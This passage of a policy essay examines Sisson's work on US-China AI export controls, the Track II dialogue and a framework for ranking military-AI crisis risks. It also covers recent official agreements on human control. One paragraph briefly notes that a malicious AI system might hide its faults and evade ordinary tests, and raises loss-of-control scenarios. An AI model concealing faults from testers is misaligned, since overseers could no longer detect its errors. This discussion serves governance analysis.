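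The monitoring that Sisson and Patt envisage is in some tension with the 2021 paper on nuclear deterrence, in which Sisson warned that surveillance for one purpose can also expose nuclear forces. The monitoring could extend underwater, where China hides its missile submarines. A system meant to prevent misunderstandings could therefore make Beijing worry about its ability to retaliate, unless the Pentagon limited what the system tracked.

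### AI competition and export controls

Sisson first set out her views on the AI competition with China at length in a brief with four co-authors. *Succeeding in the AI Competition with China* (Brandt, Kreps and colleagues, 2022) recommended action in four areas. To improve the supply of talent, the government should find out which skills are scarce and invest in technical and vocational education. It should take a larger part in setting international AI standards and talk to Chinese experts about the safety of high-risk uses. In research, it should fund privacy-preserving AI, new kinds of computing and work on AI safety. In trade and industrial policy, the Pentagon should mostly buy technology instead of developing it, and the United States should work with allies to spread chip manufacturing beyond Taiwan.

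In the brief, Brandt and colleagues called it "sensible" to continue export controls "tailored to advanced military technologies", but warned against relying only on defensive measures. Broad controls would cost American companies sales, and Chinese retaliation would hurt them further.

Sisson was more skeptical in a 2025 contribution to the Brookings collection *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a language model developed despite American restrictions. Sisson took this as a warning that hindering China's technology sector can achieve only so much, because "necessity, after all, breeds invention". She suggested that the United States concentrate on its own industry, infrastructure and talent. A less confrontational policy might also help the two countries discuss the risks of military AI.

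U.S. policy changed more than Sisson's position did between the 2022 brief and the 2025 essay. Brookings published the brief on September 30, 2022, a week before the Biden administration introduced its sweeping controls on chips. The 2025 essay criticizes those broader controls but doesn't reject narrow ones on military technology. Sisson's reasons did change. In 2022 the concern was mainly the cost to Americans, and in 2025 it was that the controls might not work.

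Ryan Hass, a China specialist writing in the same collection, agreed with Sisson. He also thought the controls had sped up China's drive for self-reliance and used up a threat that the United States might need to deter an attack on Taiwan. His second point is a problem for Sisson's own Taiwan strategy, which relies partly on threatening China's access to semiconductors. Elham Tabassi, another contributor, presented both sides and suggested restricting military applications while leaving other research open.

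R1 proves that the controls did not stop China, but they may still have slowed it, since nobody knows how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited American chips. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee in April that the controls had slowed China in the near term, and that its best models trailed American ones by several months or more. He attributed China's ability to stay that close to efficient engineering, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. If he is right, some of China's success came from gaps in the controls, which the United States could try to close.

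The best recent argument for tighter controls concerns AI that helps to build better AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, attributes the argument to Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, and to many China hawks. They argue that the first country to fully automate AI research could gain a decisive lead, and that the United States has only a short time to use its advantage in computing power. If the technology is as dangerous as they believe, the United States also needs to slow down for safety, which it can risk only if China slows down too.

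Rhodium Group estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies:

| U.S. policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Let Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

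Strict controls increase the American lead in every column. But Sisson, Hass and Chan all think pressure encourages China to innovate or to make its own chips. If strict controls turned slow growth into quick growth, the lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. Strict controls would still have given the United States a much larger lead in 2027, so the case for them is strongest if the next few years are decisive.

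American policy has moved toward strict enforcement. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses to send advanced chips to data centers in any country if they provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licenses for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on.

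In September, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that Chinese developers were catching up. By late November they were in more difficulty. Z.AI had missed the planned release date for its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI expected to go a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it lost all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be up to nine months.

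These setbacks count against the strongest reading of Sisson's essay, that attempts to slow China are "possibly fruitless". But the new chip rule has hardly had time to have an effect. One of The Business Times' sources blamed Z.AI's delay partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation, which are not export controls. In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), an American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor among several. Z.AI has also released a smaller model that it says performs as well as others three or four times its size, which is the kind of invention under pressure that Sisson described.

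Sisson's hope that a softer policy would make room for talks is harder to test. The Trump administration announced the new rule on the day the president left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). Tighter controls evidently did not rule out meetings between the two leaders, but may still make agreement harder.

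## How does Sisson propose to govern military AI?

In 2019, three years before the United States introduced its broad controls on chips, Sisson summarized a group of experts' views on the dangers of military AI. By 2025, she was proposing a method for the United States and China to decide which dangers to deal with first.

### The 2019 workshop

In August 2019, the Stimson Center held a two-day workshop at UN headquarters in New York with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and the Stanley Center. Participants came from governments, technology companies, universities and research institutes. The UN office published Sisson's summary in 2020 in *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence*, along with discussion papers by American, Russian and Chinese experts. Sisson was reporting the group's views, not necessarily her own.

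The participants thought AI had many military uses besides weapons. It could take over dull or dangerous jobs, cut the cost of logistics and collect data in places people can't reach. It had already improved intelligence and surveillance, and commanders could use the better information to avoid harming civilians. Some of the same technology might help peacekeepers understand what armed groups can do and what they want.

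They also discussed risks beyond "killer robots". Officers may come to trust a system because it is too complex to check, and then miss its errors, including those an enemy has planted by hacking it or corrupting its data. Leaders who fear being too slow may act on the system's output without checking it. The participants also worried about an arms race, in which governments waste money, hide their progress and deploy systems before testing them properly.

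They worried less about individuals, who they thought could not use AI tools on a large scale. That judgment now looks less sound. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese scholar Xiao Qian warns that AI could give small groups or even individuals biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had.

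The participants disagreed about whether anyone could use AI effectively to corrupt command and control, including the systems that warn of a nuclear attack. They also disagreed about whether existing international law could cover every military use of AI. Most agreed that governments would eventually need a mix of industry self-regulation, greater openness and international agreements, but they had no accepted definitions to build on, even for basic terms such as "autonomy".

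Wu Jinhuai, one of the Chinese contributors, was more hopeful. He argued that automation would make the outcome of a conflict easier to predict, so states would fight only if they expected to win. In her later work on Taiwan, Sisson points out that some states have gone to war when defeat was nearly certain, which is a reason to doubt Wu's argument.

### The Track II dialogue

The problem of definitions came up again in a Track II dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run since October 2019. Sisson is a member of the American delegation. The two delegations had met 11 times by January 2025, according to Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), and 14 times by June 2026.

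Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said the organizers feared an arms race between two governments that hardly talked to each other about AI. The teams met privately and published nothing for the first few years. Early on, each team wrote down how it thought AI systems could fail. Meserole considered these memos especially valuable because a country that thinks its rival is ignoring the dangers has a reason to skimp on safety too.

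The teams also discussed invented crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote hers so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident, and in some games Americans and Chinese played on the same side. This made even nuclear weapons easier to discuss and showed where the two sides misunderstood each other.

In August 2024, the American and Chinese participants published a glossary of AI terms. Brookings explains that each side wrote its own definitions so that the other would know exactly what it meant. Dong Ting, a fellow at the Tsinghua center, said that when the group discussed "meaningful human control", it wanted to find out why the two countries understood the phrase differently and whether they could agree on it.

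### How a crisis starts and spreads

Sisson's own proposal came out of this dialogue. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, published in 2025 with replies from three other members, she argues that China and the United States have a special responsibility to protect civilians because they lead in developing AI. She is particularly concerned that military AI could harm whole societies and even threaten humanity's survival.

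Sisson writes about AI-powered military crises, which are confrontations between states that begin when an AI-enabled military system fails or a government uses one dangerously. A governance regime makes such crises less likely, for example through a rule that a person must approve every missile launch. It could include anything from a joint statement to a binding treaty. A preparedness regime limits the harm if a crisis happens anyway, for example through a plan for restoring a city's power after a cyberattack. Sisson says much more about governance than about preparedness.

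Sisson divides a crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. Suppose a software fault makes an autonomous patrol boat mistake a foreign fishing boat for an attacker, and it opens fire and kills the fishermen. The fault is the initiation, the shooting is the action, and the deaths are the effect. The fishermen's government must then choose a response, which could be a rescue, an attack on the patrol boat or retaliation somewhere else. If it responds with AI-enabled systems, they could also fail or provoke the other side, and the crisis could grow.

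The fishermen's government sees the shooting but not the software fault, so it has to guess whether this is an accident or an attack. A wrong guess could start a war. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua center, suggests in his reply that crisis hotlines should include technical ways to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. This would be useful, but a government would have to reveal much about its weapons to prove that one had malfunctioned.

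Sisson lists three kinds of technical failure and four kinds of government use that can start a crisis. The examples in this table do not come from her article.

| Cause | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Technical failure: an error in the AI model that people can identify | A drone mistakes a bus for a tank, and engineers trace the mistake to its training data |
| Technical failure: an error they can't identify, including "malicious AI" | A system recommends an attack and nobody can work out why |
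| Technical failure: natural distortion of a signal | A solar storm corrupts a satellite's data |
| Government use: intentional disruption | A state floods another's radar with false signals |
| Government use: intentional destruction | A state sends AI-guided drones to destroy the radar |
| Government use: accidental or unauthorized disruption | Jamming during an exercise spreads to a neighbor's air traffic control |
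| Government use: accidental or unauthorized destruction | An officer launches an armed drone without orders |

Colin Kahl, who leads the American delegation and was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, wants the two governments to agree on what the four kinds of use mean. They would need to agree because, for example, a cyberattack that shuts down a radar for a month could count as either disruption or destruction.

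Sisson does not explain how an AI system might become malicious or endanger humanity. Treating malice as a kind of error is also a little awkward, because a malicious system, unlike a merely faulty one, might try to hide its faults, so tests that find ordinary errors could miss them. Kahl gives this danger more attention. He proposes that the two countries cooperate separately on scenarios in which people lose control of the most advanced AI models, and on keeping those models away from terrorists who want to build weapons of mass destruction.

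### Which dangers should come first?

Governments can't regulate all of these causes at once, so Sisson thinks they first need to agree on how to rank them. They could rank dangers by risk, the probability of an event multiplied by the seriousness of its effects. They could count the foreseeable scenarios in which each type of system might cause a crisis. Or they could consider maturity, how soon each technology will be ready for military use.

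The following example uses invented numbers. The probabilities are for a single year, and the seriousness scale is arbitrary.

| Failure | Probability | Seriousness | Risk | Foreseeable scenarios | Ready for use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: a surveillance drone misidentifies a ship | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 12 | Now |
| B: a nuclear warning system reports an attack that isn't happening | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 2 | In 10 years |
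| C: an autonomous patrol boat fires on civilians | 0.02 | 20 | 0.4 | 30 | In 3 years |

Ranked by risk, B comes first, followed by C and A. But if B's probability is ten times lower, its risk falls to 0.1 and it comes last. B is first whenever its probability is above 0.0004 and last whenever it is below 0.0003, and nobody could estimate the chance of such a rare event that precisely. Sisson herself says there is no accepted way to estimate the probability of any type of AI-powered military crisis.

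The other methods avoid probabilities but produce different rankings. Counting scenarios puts C first, because people can imagine many ways for a patrol boat to get into trouble. Ranking by maturity puts A first, because the drone is already in service. Both methods put B last, although it could kill far more people than the other two. Sisson notes that scenario counts are always incomplete and that predictions about technology need regular updating.

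Governments can also combine a ranking method with the severity of the harm to civilians. For example, they could rank by maturity but move anything with a seriousness above 500 to the top, which would put B first again. This is probably the best way to use the framework if human survival is a concern, because a catastrophe that has never happened will usually rank low on the other measures.

Sisson sees no reason to think any one of the methods would prevent more crises than the others, but she does not accept this as a reason to do nothing. Countries could still find it hard to agree on a method. For example, a country with a large fleet of autonomous boats would have a reason to favor whichever method ranked such boats low.

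Sun agrees that nobody can calculate the probabilities, because there is too little data on how military AI fails in practice. He prefers a hybrid approach in which governments start with the technologies closest to use, since these are the easiest to regulate, and monitor newer ones in case they advance suddenly. That is sensible if the monitoring gives enough warning, but an agreement on nuclear warning systems might take longer to negotiate than the technology takes to arrive.

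Sisson also suggests keeping detailed records of errors, such as a drone picking the wrong target. Over time, these records would provide some of the missing data. They would help most with common failures, because even a perfect log might contain no example of a rare one until it was too late.

Sun's other main concern is whether human control is real. A person may have to approve each action, may only supervise and step in when necessary, or may play no part at all. Sun thinks the last arrangement could be acceptable for some surveillance and logistics, but not for nuclear command or for choosing targets in lethal operations. He adds that even when a person is officially in charge, the role is often just "formal approval or symbolic oversight". An officer who has five seconds to approve a target a computer has chosen has only nominal control. Sisson's four phases do not distinguish this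 officer from one who has time to think.

### Can the two countries trust or check each other?

Kahl doubts that ranking the dangers would be the hardest part. Arms control is difficult when military and civilian technology look alike, and AI makes this worse. Software that could serve as a weapon may be on civilian networks as well as military ones. Even among military drones or satellites, an outsider can hardly tell which ones use AI. Inspectors would have to look inside them, which could expose the systems' weaknesses and help spies.

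He therefore recommends steps that would be worthwhile even without inspections. The two countries could exchange their principles for testing military AI, warn each other about exercises with drone swarms, and agree on how to communicate when a system behaves unexpectedly. They could promise that a person will authorize any use of weapons when their ships and aircraft meet in peacetime. Kahl also wants them to promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command and control, which is close to what Sisson recommended to the Defense Department in 2021.

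Some of these steps are easier to check than others. China would notice if the United States held a drone exercise without warning, but it would find it much harder to tell whether an American sailor had really authorized a shot.

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of the Tsinghua center, thinks the main obstacle is mistrust. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao, 2025), she describes the AI competition as a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. China, for example, sees American export controls as an attempt to hold back its development. She calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward" and suggests starting with less sensitive subjects, such as AI safety principles. She thinks a technical discussion about ranking risks, like the one Sisson proposes, would be a good start.

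Xiao puts most of the responsibility on Washington. Her claim about trust also seems too strong, because the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons while trusting each other very little, as Kahl points out. But they could count many of each other's missiles from space. If Kahl is right that AI is much harder to check, the two countries will need more trust than the Cold War rivals did, or will have to settle for more modest agreements.

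In the closing comment, Sisson accepts that the model leaves out the technical details and most of the politics. She had found that discussions of military AI tended to be either too technical for policymakers or too abstract to help them, so she deliberately simplified to get people talking about concepts and values instead of particular events. She writes that the goal is to help well-intentioned people in both countries prepare for a time when their governments are ready to cooperate, "not to prove or to predict".

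This is a fair answer to the complaint that the model is incomplete, but it also makes the model hard to judge, because the model makes no predictions that could turn out to be wrong. The best test would be to have American and Chinese experts separately rank the same ten dangers and compare their lists. The framework would serve Sisson's purpose if the exercise showed them where they disagreed and why.

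### What the two governments have agreed

Official talks have so far produced broad principles and plans to communicate. American and Chinese officials held their first government meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, as Sun recounts in the 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

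The Track II teams had already agreed on the same principle, and Kahl said with pride in the Brookings discussion that the presidents had endorsed it. The endorsement does not show that the experts persuaded the presidents, and there is no evidence that Sisson had a part in the decision.

Xi and President Donald Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new government dialogue on AI. Officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After Xi visited Washington later that month, both governments announced the dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reported that the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

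In Sisson's terms, the channel could serve both regimes by limiting the harm from an accident and keeping the response from making the crisis worse. But Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear what kinds of incidents would justify using it, or what each government would have to tell the other. Kahl's proposed list of incident types would help with this. On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also cover methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

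Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says the agreement covers "any military decisions" and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second version would not rule out a drone choosing and attacking a small target by itself.

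The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Xinhua's Russian-language report *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. The report attributes this statement only to Xi and does not mention an agreement on military decisions. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

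Even Bessent's broader version would not meet Sun's standard, because a person can be involved in a decision without having a real chance to change it. It would also do little about the technical failures on Sisson's list. A commander who relies on a faulty warning system could order a disastrous attack even if humans were in charge at every step.
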